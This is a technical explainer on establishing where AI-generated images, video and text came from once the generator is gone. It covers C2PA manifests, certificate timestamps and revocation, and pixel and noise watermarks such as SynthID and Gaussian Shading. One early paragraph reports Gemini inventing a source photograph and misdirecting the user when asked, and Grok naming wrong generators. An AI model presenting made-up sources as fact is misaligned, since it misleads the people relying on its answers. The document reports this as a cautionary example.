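# Tracing where AI-generated images, video and text came from when the generator is gone

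## What can be asked of a file whose generator is gone

The provenance of an image, video or text covers who or what made it, from what material, and how people changed it afterwards. Since AI systems began to produce media that pass for photographs or human writing, companies and researchers have developed ways to establish provenance. A company can attach a signed record to each file, or hide a signal in the pixels or the wording. An examiner can also look for statistical regularities that an AI model leaves in its output. Most of these methods work best while the company behind the model still runs it and answers requests. But services close while their output stays in circulation, and people crop it, edit it and feed it into other AI tools.

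A reporter might have a copy of a clip that somebody made in late 2025 with Sora, the video service whose app and website OpenAI closed in April 2026. Its maker replaced the background with another company's AI editor, cropped the frame and posted the result without its metadata. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), every Sora video at launch carried a visible watermark and C2PA metadata, a digitally signed record of origin in an industry format, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. The reporter's copy has neither the metadata nor the visible mark, which was cropped out, and the search tools belong to OpenAI. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a LessWrong post, reports tests of the metadata on Sora 2 videos and concludes that OpenAI's metadata claim was false. It also notes that subscribers to the $200-a-month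 plan could download videos with no visible mark, so the absence of a mark does not rule out Sora.

### Four questions inside one word

The reporter's term "provenance" covers four questions: whether AI made all or part of the file, which generator (AI model) produced it, which account or session on that generator was used, and which piece of media, called the parent, it was directly made from. For the clip, the answer to the first question, detection, is yes. The generator question has two correct answers, Sora and the editor, and the account question may also have two. The parent is the Sora original, which may have had its own parent, such as a photograph the user uploaded.

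People confuse these questions without noticing, and the tools' answers can mix them up too. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, used Google's Gemini to make a picture of Donald Trump, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course, then uploaded it to Gemini. Gemini correctly said the image was artificially generated or edited, but it also described an "original photograph" without the mascot, taken in March 2024 at a golf club in Florida. Novak could find no such photograph, and when he asked for it, Gemini linked to a picture of the two men shaking hands. He also had the chatbot Grok make its own version of the scene. When he asked about that image from a different account, Grok answered that it was almost certainly AI-made and suggested Flux or Midjourney as the source. Both chatbots were right that the images were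 artificial, but Gemini invented a source photograph and Grok named the wrong generators. Two replies are too few to give an error rate, but they show how easily a correct answer to one question can make a wrong answer to the next seem credible.

A negative result establishes even less. Google's public checker, SynthID.com, correctly found no watermark in the Grok image, because it looks only for marks from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. That result is slight evidence about which generator made the image and leaves open whether AI made it at all. A positive result can also mislead. If one of those companies made the editing tool in the reporter's case, the checker may find that company's mark, which would correctly identify the last edit but give the reporter no information about Sora.

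In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the Google DeepMind system behind that checker and insist on the same separation. They argue that even a perfectly reliable AI detector would typically leave the finer origin unknown, and they expect better generators to make it harder to get from detection to origin. Which account made the file is a finer question still. A watermark can carry a payload, a string of bits such as a user number, and one version of Google's system carries 136 bits, enough to number about 9 × 10⁴⁰ things. But a user number identifies a customer only if the provider (the company or group that runs the generator) still has the table that links numbers to customers. Sora videos sometimes needed no such table. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that many had a moving visible mark with the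 creator's name in it. Such a name, if genuine, would answer the account question but leave the parent unknown.

Resemblance doesn't establish which source a file was made from either. In *On the Origin of Synthetic Information by Means of Steganographic Inheritance*, Chang and Echizen (2026) imagine two independent photographs of the same person. Someone feeds one of them to a generator that keeps the face and changes the expression, pose, clothes and background. The new image comes from only that photograph, yet all three match as pictures of the same face. Even if the reporter found the true source, it would show what the clip was made from but not which tool altered it.

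### Marks placed in advance, traces found afterwards

There are two broad ways to get these answers. In cooperative embedding, the provider places an origin signal in or on the media when the generator makes it. In passive inference, an examiner works out the origin later from features that nobody added for that purpose. Farid's *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI* draws nearly the same distinction and gives a toy example of cooperative embedding, which is to adjust every tenth pixel so that its colour value is even. The eye cannot see the change, and the pattern is unlikely to arise naturally. If each value in an unmarked image were independently and equally likely to be even or odd, 100 such pixels would all be even by chance with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

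The great advantage of a planted signal is that the examiner knows beforehand what to look for and can say how often chance would produce it. Farid's pattern would not survive a simple resize, but working systems are more robust and also more complicated. Gowal and colleagues point out that the bits their kind of detector reads do not usually behave like fair coins, so they set the threshold using held-out sets of marked and unmarked images. The false positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the test wrongly accepts, then depends on how well those sets resemble the files people actually submit.

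Cooperative embedding works only if the provider marked the file when it was generated, the mark has survived, and somebody still has the detector and its keys. Tracing a whole chain of edits also requires every tool in the chain to have taken part. Chang and Echizen's scheme hides a short code computed from the parent image inside each new image, and they concede that an outside tool (one that adds none of the original provider's marks) breaks the chain at that point.

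Passive inference requires nothing from the provider, so it is the only recourse for models that people run on their own computers and for companies that never marked their output. It has a weaker basis than watermarking, in which the provider and the detector work together. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, describe the relationship between developers and passive detectors as adversarial, because developers train generators to produce output statistically indistinguishable from human media and the detector relies on the places where that training falls short. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) notes that methods for attributing media to a specific model often assume access to its internals or its training data, which an examiner lacks once the generator is gone. According to the European Union's voluntary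 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by working groups under Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, such forensic detection is not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements.

A provider's search of its own archive falls between the two. The provider computes a short code from each output, stores it, and later compares a queried file against the store. This adds nothing to the file that someone could remove, but it depends on the provider's records. False matches also increase as the store grows. If an unrelated item has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a store of ten billion items would return about ten false matches for every query. Gowal and colleagues see the same problem and conclude that a provider needs retention rules, such as keeping the codes only for a set period. Under such a rule, the code for a file that turns up years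 later may have been deleted before the service closed.

### How a generator makes an image

Several later tests look for traces left by a particular stage of image generation. Many image and video generators are latent diffusion models, which do most of their work on a compressed version of the picture called the latent. An encoder turns pixels into a latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. In the first Stable Diffusion models, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel became a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four values per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers.

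In training, the developers take the latent z₀ of a real picture and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = a_t · z₀ + b_t · ε

As the step number t rises, a_t falls and b_t grows, until almost nothing but noise remains at the last step. A neural network learns to estimate ε from the noisy latent, the step number and the caption. Generation works in reverse, starting from pure noise drawn from a random seed. The network estimates the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of that estimate. The program repeats this, often for a few dozen steps, and the decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. If the program adds no fresh noise between steps, the starting noise, the prompt and the model's weights (its learned numbers) completely determine the result. An examiner who has the weights can therefore estimate the starting noise by running the process approximately backwards, which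 is called inversion.

A provider can hide a watermark in the starting noise, but the detector then has to invert the image to read it, which requires the original model or a close substitute. A provider can also add the watermark to the finished pixels. Google chose this method for SynthID because a single detector then works for many models and doesn't need the generator, so it can still read the watermark after the generator is gone. The denoising network and the decoder also leave unintended regularities in the image, called model traces. The decoder is a likely source because it enlarges a coarse grid into a full picture by the same operations every time. Developers often build new models around an existing decoder, so such a trace may identify only a family of generators.

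The same machinery explains regeneration, which means passing existing media through a generative model to produce a new version. A common method is to encode the original, add noise up to an intermediate step and denoise from there. The layout and most of the content survive a little noise, but heavy noise leaves little more than the rough composition. A decoder redraws every pixel in either case, so fine pixel patterns can be damaged even where the picture looks unchanged.

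### How a language model picks its words

A language model reads the text so far and gives a score to every token, a word or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities,

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the score of token i and T, the temperature, sets how far unlikely tokens get a chance. The program draws one token at random, appends it and starts again.

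To watermark text, the provider usually lets a secret key influence which token comes up in that draw. A detector with the key later checks whether the text shows the expected bias. This works only where the model had a choice. After "The capital of France is", one token has nearly all the probability, so the key can hardly affect the result. Susser and colleagues note that computer code typically carries a weaker watermark than a story for this reason. Text has no decoder or pixel grid, and it loses any file metadata when someone pastes it elsewhere, so only the sequence of tokens is left to examine.

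### Ways of being gone

A generator can be gone in several ways, which leave different tests possible. A provider may close a service but keep the weights. When OpenAI announced the end of Sora, a spokesperson told Axios that the research team would continue working on world simulation for robotics (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The Information has since reported on plans to bring Sora back (*OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*). Both reports make it plausible that the technology survives, but neither proves that anyone kept the exact version that made a given clip. If the weights still exist, the provider can invert an image or generate new samples for comparison.

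Once the weights are deleted, nobody can produce new reference samples, and a test that relies on inversion has to use a related model, which reduces its accuracy by an unknown amount. A detector for marks in the finished pixels works as before if someone kept it.

Sometimes the provider still has everything but will not share it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists internal tools for recognising Sora's video and audio. An outsider may be unable to tell a refusal from a deletion, but it is worth finding out which it is, because a court or a regulator can sometimes reverse a refusal.

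Tracing is hardest when the provider is unknown. The examiner has nobody to ask and doesn't know which detector applies, so they have to try the available ones in turn. Each detector covers only its own group of generators, and each additional test adds another chance of a false match.

### What may outlive the generator

The first things to check are the marks in the file, since they travel with it, but most are useless without a detector and its keys. Under the EU code, a company must hand its detection tool to the market surveillance authorities if it stops offering the tool without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business. That helps an authority more than a reporter, and the code binds only companies that signed it. *PP-Mark* (2026) proposes a watermark that people can verify without a central service.

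Logs are more easily lost. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora after any final export window. The EU code makes logging optional and requires companies that do log to delete the records once they have served their purpose. Which account generated a file is therefore likely to be the first thing that can no longer be determined.

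Archived outputs outlast the generator because they sit on platforms, in users' exports and in research collections that the provider does not control. They can supply candidate parents and show what the generator's output looked like. Related models, such as a successor or an open model with the same decoder, may also survive.

The table lists the tests alongside these remains. "Pool" means the set of candidate parents an examiner has gathered, and "trait" means the parent's short code in a scheme like Chang and Echizen's.

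| Test | Question it addresses | Mark still in the file | Detector and keys | Provider's logs | Archived outputs | Generator or a relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Generator or provider, as declared | Yes | Public software and trusted certificates | No | No | No |
| Watermark in the finished pixels | Generator or provider | Yes | Yes | Only to link a payload to an account | No | No |
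| Watermark in the starting noise | Generator or provider | Yes | Yes | Only to link a payload to an account | No | Yes, for inversion |
| Hidden trait | Parent | Yes | Yes | No | The parent must be in the pool | No |
| Search for the parent by similarity | Parent | No | No | No | The parent must be in the pool | No |
| Provider's search of its own archive | Generator, sometimes account | No | The provider's search tool | Yes | Stored codes can stand in for them | No |
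| Model traces | Generator or family | No | No | No | Yes, as reference samples | Can supply the samples instead |
| Text watermark | Generator or provider | Yes, in enough text | Yes | Only to link a payload to an account | No | Usually only its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens |
| Unmarked text | Detection, sometimes generator | No | No | No | Yes, as reference samples | Helps |

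## Reading the signed metadata

An examiner usually begins with the signed metadata because free public software can read it without the provider's help. The common format, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from a standards body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Version 2.3 of its technical specification (C2PA, 2026) sets out how a validator, the program that checks a file, should work. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives 2.4 as the current version, so newer validators may differ in some details.

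### What the signature covers

C2PA calls the record in a file a manifest. The manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as that an AI model created it or that somebody cropped it. It also contains a claim, which lists the assertions and names the software that assembled the record, and a digital signature over the claim.

One assertion normally has to contain a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that comes out completely different if even one bit of the input changes. With H for the hash function, the parts fit together like this:

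h_file = H(file, leaving out the manifest)

h_i = H(assertion i), where one of the assertions contains h_file

signature = Sign(private key, claim), where the claim contains h_1, h_2, …, h_n

If somebody alters one pixel, the file no longer matches h_file. If they update the assertion containing h_file, it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they update the claim too, the signature no longer verifies, and only the holder of the private key can make a new valid one.

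### What each check establishes

A file can hold several manifests. The last one, called the active manifest, should match the current file, so the validator hashes the file and compares the result with the hash recorded in that manifest. A match means that nobody has changed the hashed bytes since the signing tool made the manifest. The hash has to skip the manifest itself, and the signing tool may also leave out other parts, such as ordinary camera metadata. Validators report these extra exclusions as a notice, not an error. The notice is worth checking for because changes to the excluded parts don't affect the hash.

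A mismatch may mean that somebody changed the file or that the manifest belongs to a different file. According to the specification, a validator cannot tell which.

The manifest also includes a certificate, which ties a public key to a named organisation. If the signature verifies with that key, whoever held the matching private key signed this exact claim. But anybody can make a certificate with OpenAI's name in it. The validator therefore follows the chain of certificates from the signer, through any intermediate issuers, to a root certificate, and checks that the root is on a trust list, such as the one C2PA publishes. The manifest must include every certificate in the chain below the root. This check needs nothing from the provider, so it still works after the provider has closed.

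The checking site that C2PA recommends reports the outcome as "Valid" or "Trusted". Valid means that the record and the content are intact, and Trusted means that the signer is also on C2PA's list. A manifest that names OpenAI but is only Valid could have come from anyone. An unlisted signer may still be honest, though. C2PA launched its product testing programme in June 2025, and only 54 products from 31 companies had passed by mid-May 2026, while other tools also write manifests. Validators can use additional trust lists, and some let users add signers they know. The same file can therefore be trusted in one validator and untrusted in another, so an examiner should note which validator and list produced the result.

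### Genuine signatures on false statements

A file can pass all of these checks and still carry a false statement. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack exploited a fault in a Nikon Z6 III to make the camera sign an AI-made picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the picture then passed validation. The signature was genuine because a Nikon camera had signed the file, even though the picture was not a photograph.

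An AI provider has less reason to sign a false statement that its model made something, and a true but misleading statement is the likelier problem. If somebody runs a real photograph through an AI editor and changes almost nothing, a trusted manifest can correctly record that AI was used and still lead viewers to think the scene is fake. The examiner needs to read the listed actions as well as the headline label.

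The signer does not vouch for every assertion. The claim lists "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, separately from "gathered" ones, which came from other software or from people. A caption typed by a user is a gathered assertion. Since one signature covers both kinds, an examiner who reads only a summary could mistake the user's caption for the provider's own statement.

The compulsory parts of a manifest include an identifier for that specific version of the file, but they don't name an account. The identifier might lead to an account if the provider logged the two together and still has the logs.

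### How a file carries its ancestors

When a tool builds on existing media, it should record them as ingredients. Each entry includes a relationship: `parentOf` for the file the tool opened and changed, `componentOf` for material it placed into the result, and `inputTo` for material it fed into a process such as an AI model. A manifest can have at most one `parentOf` entry. The tool should also copy the ingredients' own manifests into the new file. Every later file derived from the original then contains the original record and the certificates needed to check it, so an examiner can read the record without the generator.

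Suppose one company's generator makes an image, a second company's editor replaces the background, and a third company's program shrinks the result and exports it again. If all three write manifests, the final file contains:

1. M1, which the generator's provider signed. It records that an AI model created the image and contains a hash of the original file.
2. M2, which the editor's company signed. It names the original as its parent, lists the edit and contains a hash of the edited file.
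3. M3, which the exporter's company signed. It names the edited file as its parent, lists the resizing and contains a hash of the final file.

The validator compares the final file with the hash in M3 and can check the signatures on all three manifests. It cannot check the hashes in M1 and M2 because the two earlier files are missing. C2PA therefore requires each tool to validate the file it opens and record the result. So the link between the original and the edited image depends on the second company's signed statement that its editor opened a file with M1 attached. A faulty or dishonest editor could attach a genuine M1 to an unrelated picture.

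If somebody still has the original file, the examiner can hash it and confirm that M1 belongs to it. M1 may also contain a thumbnail, which shows roughly what the parent looked like even if no copy survives. A later tool may remove some of an ancestor's assertions, for example to protect privacy, but it must list what it removed, and it may not remove the file hash or the list of actions.

The chain breaks when a tool does not write a manifest, and the result depends on which tool it was and what it did with the existing manifests.

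| What happens | Manifests in the final file | What the examiner can read |
|---|---|---|
| All three tools write manifests | M1, M2, M3 | The whole history |
| The generator writes none | M2, M3 | Both later steps, starting from a file of unknown provenance |
| The editor discards M1 and writes none | M3 | The export, starting from a file of unknown provenance |
| The editor leaves M1 in place without updating it | M1, M3 | The export and a lead to the generator, with a recorded mismatch between M1 and the file the exporter opened |
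| The exporter discards everything | None | Nothing |
| The exporter leaves M1 and M2 in place without updating them | M1, M2 | A lead to the generator and the editor, but M2 does not match the file |

The third row is the easiest to misread. M3 can pass every check and be rated Trusted even though the only company named in it is the maker of an export program. The examiner should look at how the earliest manifest begins. Each ordinary manifest has to record that its tool either created the file or opened an existing one, so a history that starts with "opened" is missing its beginning. Validators also report a notice when an ingredient has no manifest of its own, except for `inputTo` ingredients. An unsigned picture fed into an AI model may therefore produce no notice, so the examiner has to read the list of ingredients as well as the notices.

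The rows with a mismatch give only leads. M1 may be left over from the real original, or somebody may have copied it from another file.

### Expired and revoked certificates

Every certificate has an end date, and a closed provider has little reason to renew its own. After that date, an old signature's validity depends mainly on whether it has a trusted timestamp. When a tool signs a manifest, it can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that signs the hash together with the date and time. The tool stores the reply in the manifest. If the manifest has a timestamp, a validator checks whether the signer's certificate was valid at the recorded time. Otherwise, it checks whether the certificate is valid today.

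An examiner in 2029 might check a file signed in March 2026 with a certificate valid from January 2026 to January 2027. The signature will pass with a trusted timestamp from March 2026 but fail without one, even though the file is unchanged. The validator reports this failure under a different code from the one for a signature that does not match, and the examiner should not treat it as a sign of tampering. It means that nobody can show when the signature was made, so someone who obtained the key after the certificate expired could have produced it.

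The timestamp remains valid after the time-stamping authority's certificate expires, and the validator checks it against a separate trust list without contacting the authority. The timestamp proves that the signature existed by a certain time, but the image could be much older. Some manifests also contain a time from the signing tool's clock, but validators don't use that time to decide whether a certificate had expired.

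C2PA recommends timestamps but does not require them. A later manifest can add one to an earlier signature, but the recorded time has to fall within the term of the signer's certificate. Files from a provider that has just closed can therefore be timestamped only until that certificate expires.

An issuer can revoke a certificate before it expires, perhaps because somebody stole the key. If the validator learns of the revocation, a signature without a trusted timestamp fails no matter when the provider made it. Timestamps should prevent this. C2PA's *Security Considerations* lists as an advantage that an issuer can revoke only some of the signatures made with a certificate, according to their timestamps.

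The detailed rules are stricter. If the signing tool stored the issuer's reply that the certificate was in good standing in the file, a validator may accept that reply together with the timestamp without checking further. If the file contains no usable reply, the validator can ask the issuer online. Version 2.3 then accepts a revoked certificate only if the timestamp is earlier than the revocation and falls within the period that the issuer's reply covers. Such replies usually cover a few days, so one fetched in 2029 would not cover a signature from 2026. A validator that followed the text literally would reject that signature even if the issuer had revoked the certificate long after the provider used it.

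Validators can also mistakenly accept a revoked certificate. They may skip the online revocation check, partly because the query can reveal to an outsider which file somebody is examining, or the issuer's server may not answer. In both cases the validator only issues a notice, so it can return a "Trusted" result without completing the check.

Nikon first suspended its signing service, but PetaPixel points out that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then confirmed it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued. heise online's *Photo news* reports that the problem affected all of Nikon's C2PA cameras and that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images. Revoking every certificate can also make genuine pictures fail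 the same check if they have no timestamp. An AI provider with a stolen key would face the same choice, and if it later closed, nobody could re-sign its old output.

An old signature can fail for two further reasons. C2PA can stop trusting a root certificate from a given date, though signatures with earlier timestamps still pass. It can also withdraw a signature algorithm. Validators still accept old signatures if C2PA moves the algorithm to its deprecated list, but reject them if C2PA removes the algorithm entirely. The deprecated list is empty in version 2.3.

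### Files that arrive without a manifest

Often a file has no signed metadata left to validate. A screenshot is a new file made from the pixels on the screen, without the original's metadata, and C2PA warns that re-exporting a file through an ordinary tool can remove the manifest. Platforms have been another major cause of loss. Collomosse and Parsons wrote in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (2024) that all social media sites routinely stripped this metadata from images.

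That can no longer be assumed of every platform, since C2PA's 2026 guidance names LinkedIn and YouTube as sites that display Content Credentials. But a platform can read a manifest on upload, show a label and still serve copies without the manifest. The guidance gives no figures for how often manifests survive. In a particular case, an examiner can test this by posting a file with a known manifest to the same platform, downloading it by the same route and validating the copy. The result applies to the platform as it works now, which may not be how it worked when somebody posted the clip.

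A file may also never have had a manifest, as the tests of Sora 2 videos described on LessWrong suggest. OpenAI now puts C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and its public checker looks for both. OpenAI says the checker may still find nothing in an image its tools made, because the metadata is gone, the watermark has degraded, the image came from an unsupported source, or the image is older than these signals.

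### Getting a lost manifest back

A manifest stripped from a file may survive in a database, which C2PA calls a manifest repository, because some providers keep copies. A soft binding can match the file to its stored manifest. This is either a watermark that carries an identifier or a perceptual hash, a code computed from the picture that stays the same or nearly the same after small changes. The cryptographic hash in the manifest can't be used to find the match once a platform compresses the image again, because the new file no longer matches that hash.

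Collomosse and Parsons describe a system, built by Adobe for its Firefly generator, that computes perceptual hashes for many millions of images a day. Adobe trained a neural network to give nearly the same hash to an image and to a resized or recompressed copy, and a different hash after an edit that changes the content. A search finds the stored hashes closest to the query's, and a second network compares the query with each candidate to reject false matches.

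With a perceptual hash alone, an examiner cannot tell whether an image lost its manifest or never had one. A watermark shows that it had one and supplies an exact key for looking it up. In Adobe's TrustMark, correcting up to four wrong bits takes 28 of the watermark's 100 bits, leaving 72 for the identifier. That is enough to number about 4.7 × 10²¹ images but far too little to hold a manifest. Somebody could copy a watermark onto an unrelated picture, so the system compares the picture with a perceptual hash stored in the recovered manifest.

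This works well for copies but less well for edited versions. If somebody has replaced the background, Adobe's perceptual hash should fail to match, because Adobe trained it to stop altered images from inheriting the original's record. The watermark may survive the same edit and lead to the right manifest, but the comparison with the stored hash can then fail, just as it would for a copied watermark. The manifest is still a useful lead, but an examiner should compare the picture with any thumbnail in it before relying on it. Even for a plain copy, a recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an embedded one. Its signature may still be valid, but its cryptographic hash no longer matches the file, so only the soft binding connects the two.

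The lookup also fails if the repository closes. Collomosse and Parsons propose a shared ledger, run by several independent parties, that would direct each watermark identifier to the right repository. The ledger could outlive a provider, but if it stores only the repository's address, that address would stop working. The same problem affects files that were made with only a link to a manifest on the provider's server, not an embedded manifest. Somebody would have to copy the manifests to another repository before the closure and update the ledger or the links. Copying would not affect the signatures, since each manifest contains its certificates and, if the signing tool requested one, its timestamp.

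## Testing images and video for a watermark

A watermark is in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot or an upload that strips the signed metadata. Whether anyone can still read it after the generator closes depends mainly on where the provider put it.

### Marks added to the finished image

Google's SynthID-Image adds its mark after the generator has finished. It uses two neural networks: an encoder, which changes the pixels slightly, and a detector, which looks for the change. Google trains them together, and each round of training works roughly like this:

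1. The encoder takes an image and a payload and produces a marked copy, which has to look nearly the same as the original.
2. The program applies a random edit, such as a crop or JPEG compression, to both versions.
3. The detector tries to tell the marked version from the unmarked one and, as a separate task, to read the payload.
4. The program adjusts the networks to reduce the detector's mistakes.

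The edits in step 2 train the encoder to make marks that survive ordinary handling. The encoder also learns to fit the mark to each image, so a mark copied onto another image is less likely to pass the test.

For a queried image, the detector produces a score. Gowal and colleagues turn this into a probability by comparing it with the scores of n images known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

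If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the image being tested, the p-value is (4 + 1)/10,000, or 0.0005. The lowest p-value possible with this set is 1 in 10,000, so supporting a claim of one false alarm in a million takes about a million comparison images. Readers who are given only a verdict need to know how large the comparison set was and what was in it to judge the result.

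Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs from the research collection ImageNet. They applied 30 ordinary edits at full strength and set the threshold so that, on average, 0.1% of unmarked images were wrongly identified as marked. The detector recognised 99.72% of the marked images, compared with 83.37% for the best rival, Meta's WAM. After combinations of edits, SynthID-O's detection rate was 98.06% and WAM's was 55.96%.

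StegaStamp, an older system of the same type, recognised every image after the strongest noise and the strongest loss of quality, but only 15 to 16% after the strongest spatial edits, such as crops and rotations. The result for spatial edits is the relevant one for a cropped file like the reporter's clip. StegaStamp's marks were also the most visible of any system in the test.

The SynthID-O figures are good, but Google measured them on its own product, using photographs rather than AI-generated images. The version Google uses for its own services may perform differently. Edits also damage the payload more easily than the mark. After combined edits at full strength, the detector read 89.46% of the payload bits correctly, so about 14 of the 136 bits were wrong before any error correction. As PPC Land points out, a file can therefore register as watermarked even if its payload is unreadable.

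To use such a detector after a closure, an examiner needs its threshold as well as any keys. Google's detector also reads marks from other companies' generators, so those marks should stay readable if one of the companies closes, provided Google continues to support old versions of the mark. Gowal and colleagues note that an image in circulation keeps the version it was made with, and that each additional version makes detection take more computation. The trained networks for StegaStamp, WAM and several similar systems are public, so an examiner can keep a copy.

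### Marks built into the generator's decoder

A provider can also change the generator so that everything it produces is already marked, as Stable Signature does. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, the developers first train a watermark encoder and an extractor, much like the two networks in SynthID. They then keep the extractor fixed and retrain the generator's decoder until the extractor reads the same 48-bit signature from all of the decoder's output.

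The signature identifies that copy of the decoder, so to tell customers apart, the provider would have to retrain a separate copy for each. A photograph that a user uploads for editing also picks up the signature if it passes through the decoder, so a match doesn't show that AI created the whole scene.

An examiner can test an image without the generator by running the extractor on it and comparing the result with the signature. The extractor returns 48 bits for any image, even one without a watermark, so a saved extractor is of little use unless someone also kept a record of the signature.

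*Image Generation Models* reports a detection rate of 99% for newly generated images, with about one false alarm per billion real images. Ordinary edits reduce detection considerably. In *Gaussian Shading*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that Stable Signature's detector detected every unedited image but only about half after nine kinds of strong edit, at a nominal false positive rate of one in a million. They were comparing it with their own system and used their own implementations of both.

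### How many bits have to match

Edits usually damage some of a watermark's bits, so a detector has to accept an imperfect match. The more damage it tolerates, the more likely it is to accept an unmarked image by chance.

Suppose a provider gives each customer a random 64-bit number and hides it in that customer's images. The provider accepts a match if at least m bits agree. If the image is unmarked and each bit agrees with probability 1/2, the chance of accepting it is

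P = (1 / 2⁶⁴) · Σ C(64, k), summed from k = m to k = 64

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 64.

With a threshold of 48 bits, P is about 3.9 in 100,000. That may be low enough for a comparison with one suspected customer, but a provider comparing an unmarked image with a million customers would expect about 39 false matches. With a threshold of 52 bits, the expected number falls to about 0.23, a roughly one in five chance of at least one false match.

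The provider can raise the threshold further, but it will then miss more genuine marks. The last column of the table assumes an edit that leaves each bit with an independent 85% chance of still being correct.

| Bits that must match | Chance of a false match per comparison | Expected false matches among a million customers | Marked images accepted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 64 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 | 99% |
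| 52 of 64 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.23 | 85% |
| 56 of 64 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0003 | 36% |

A longer message makes this trade-off much easier. With 256 bits, a threshold of 178, or about 70%, gives fewer false matches than a threshold of 56 out of 64, and almost every image with 85% of its bits correct would pass. But a longer message is harder to embed without making the watermark visible or fragile.

By the same formula, Stable Signature's false alarm rate of one in a billion requires at least 44 of 48 bits to match. Probably nobody has measured that rate directly, since doing so would take billions of test images. The calculation also assumes that the bits read from an unmarked image are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which they usually aren't.

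Random customer numbers solve part of this problem. A random number agrees with any given bit half the time, whatever the extractor tends to return, so 39 is still correct as an average over all the ways of assigning the numbers. But each customer keeps the same number for every image. If unmarked images tend to give similar bits, the few customers whose numbers are close to that pattern will repeatedly come up as false matches. Before accusing anyone, an examiner with access to the extractor should run a few thousand unmarked images through it and check whether the same number keeps appearing.

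### Marks in the starting noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) describes an early method that writes a pattern into the frequencies of the starting noise. The detector inverts the image to estimate that noise, then looks for the pattern. Inversion worked well enough without the prompt, which an examiner rarely has. Tree-Ring can indicate that an image is marked, but the mark doesn't contain a customer number.

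Yang and colleagues' Gaussian Shading carries 256 bits. For a 512 × 512 image from Stable Diffusion, the starting noise consists of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The program marks an image in four steps:

1. It copies each of the 256 bits 64 times, which fills all 16,384 positions.
2. It encrypts the copies with a secret key, so that they look like coin flips.
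3. It draws each noise value at random, from the positive half of the bell curve if the encrypted bit is 1 and from the negative half if it is 0.
4. It generates the image from this noise in the normal way.

Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell this noise from ordinary random noise, so the mark doesn't reduce the quality of the images.

To read the mark, the detector turns the image back into a latent, inverts it in 50 steps with an empty prompt, and records the sign of each estimated noise value. It decrypts these signs with the key and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. If inversion recovered only 60% of the signs correctly and the errors were independent, the vote would still get about 95% of the message bits right.

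The examiner can read the watermark without knowing many of the original settings. Yang and colleagues generated images in 10 to 100 steps, inverted them in 10 to 100 steps, and read at least 99.9% of the bits in every combination. They got similar results with five samplers, the procedures that remove the noise step by step. None of the five adds fresh noise along the way, and the method relies on this. If a provider used a sampler that does add noise, its watermarks may not be reliably readable, even with the model's weights.

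The mark also survived most edits in tests. Across the nine edits, which included heavy JPEG compression and blurring, the detector found 99.6 to 99.8% of the images, compared with about 90% for Tree-Ring. In a simulation with a million customers, it traced nearly every image to the right customer after seven of the edits, and 95.47% after a strong change in brightness. It first checked whether the image was marked, then chose the customer with the most matching bits. The first check is essential because even an unmarked photograph will match some customer more closely than the others.

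Gowal and colleagues point out that these tests left out rotations and flips. That is a serious gap for a mark whose bits each have a fixed position in a grid. An examiner can flip or rotate a suspect image back and test it again, though every extra attempt adds a chance of a false match. Cropping is harder to undo because part of the picture is missing. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly as crops became more severe.

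Newer schemes use a different pattern of signs for every image. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, tested two of them, called PRC and Gaussian Shading++. PRC stands for pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code that looks random to anyone without the key. Its decoder returns a message only if the signs satisfy a set of secret checks, and otherwise reports that there is no watermark. At a false positive rate of at most one in a million, the two schemes gave these results on two sets of prompts:

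| Edit | PRC | Gaussian Shading++ |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 70 | 94–97% | 98% |
| Blur with a radius of 3 pixels | 84–91% | 98–99% |
| Median filter, which smooths fine detail | 86–88% | 96–97% |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging again | 99% | Nearly 100% |

None of these edits crops or rotates the picture, so the results say little about a file like the reporter's.

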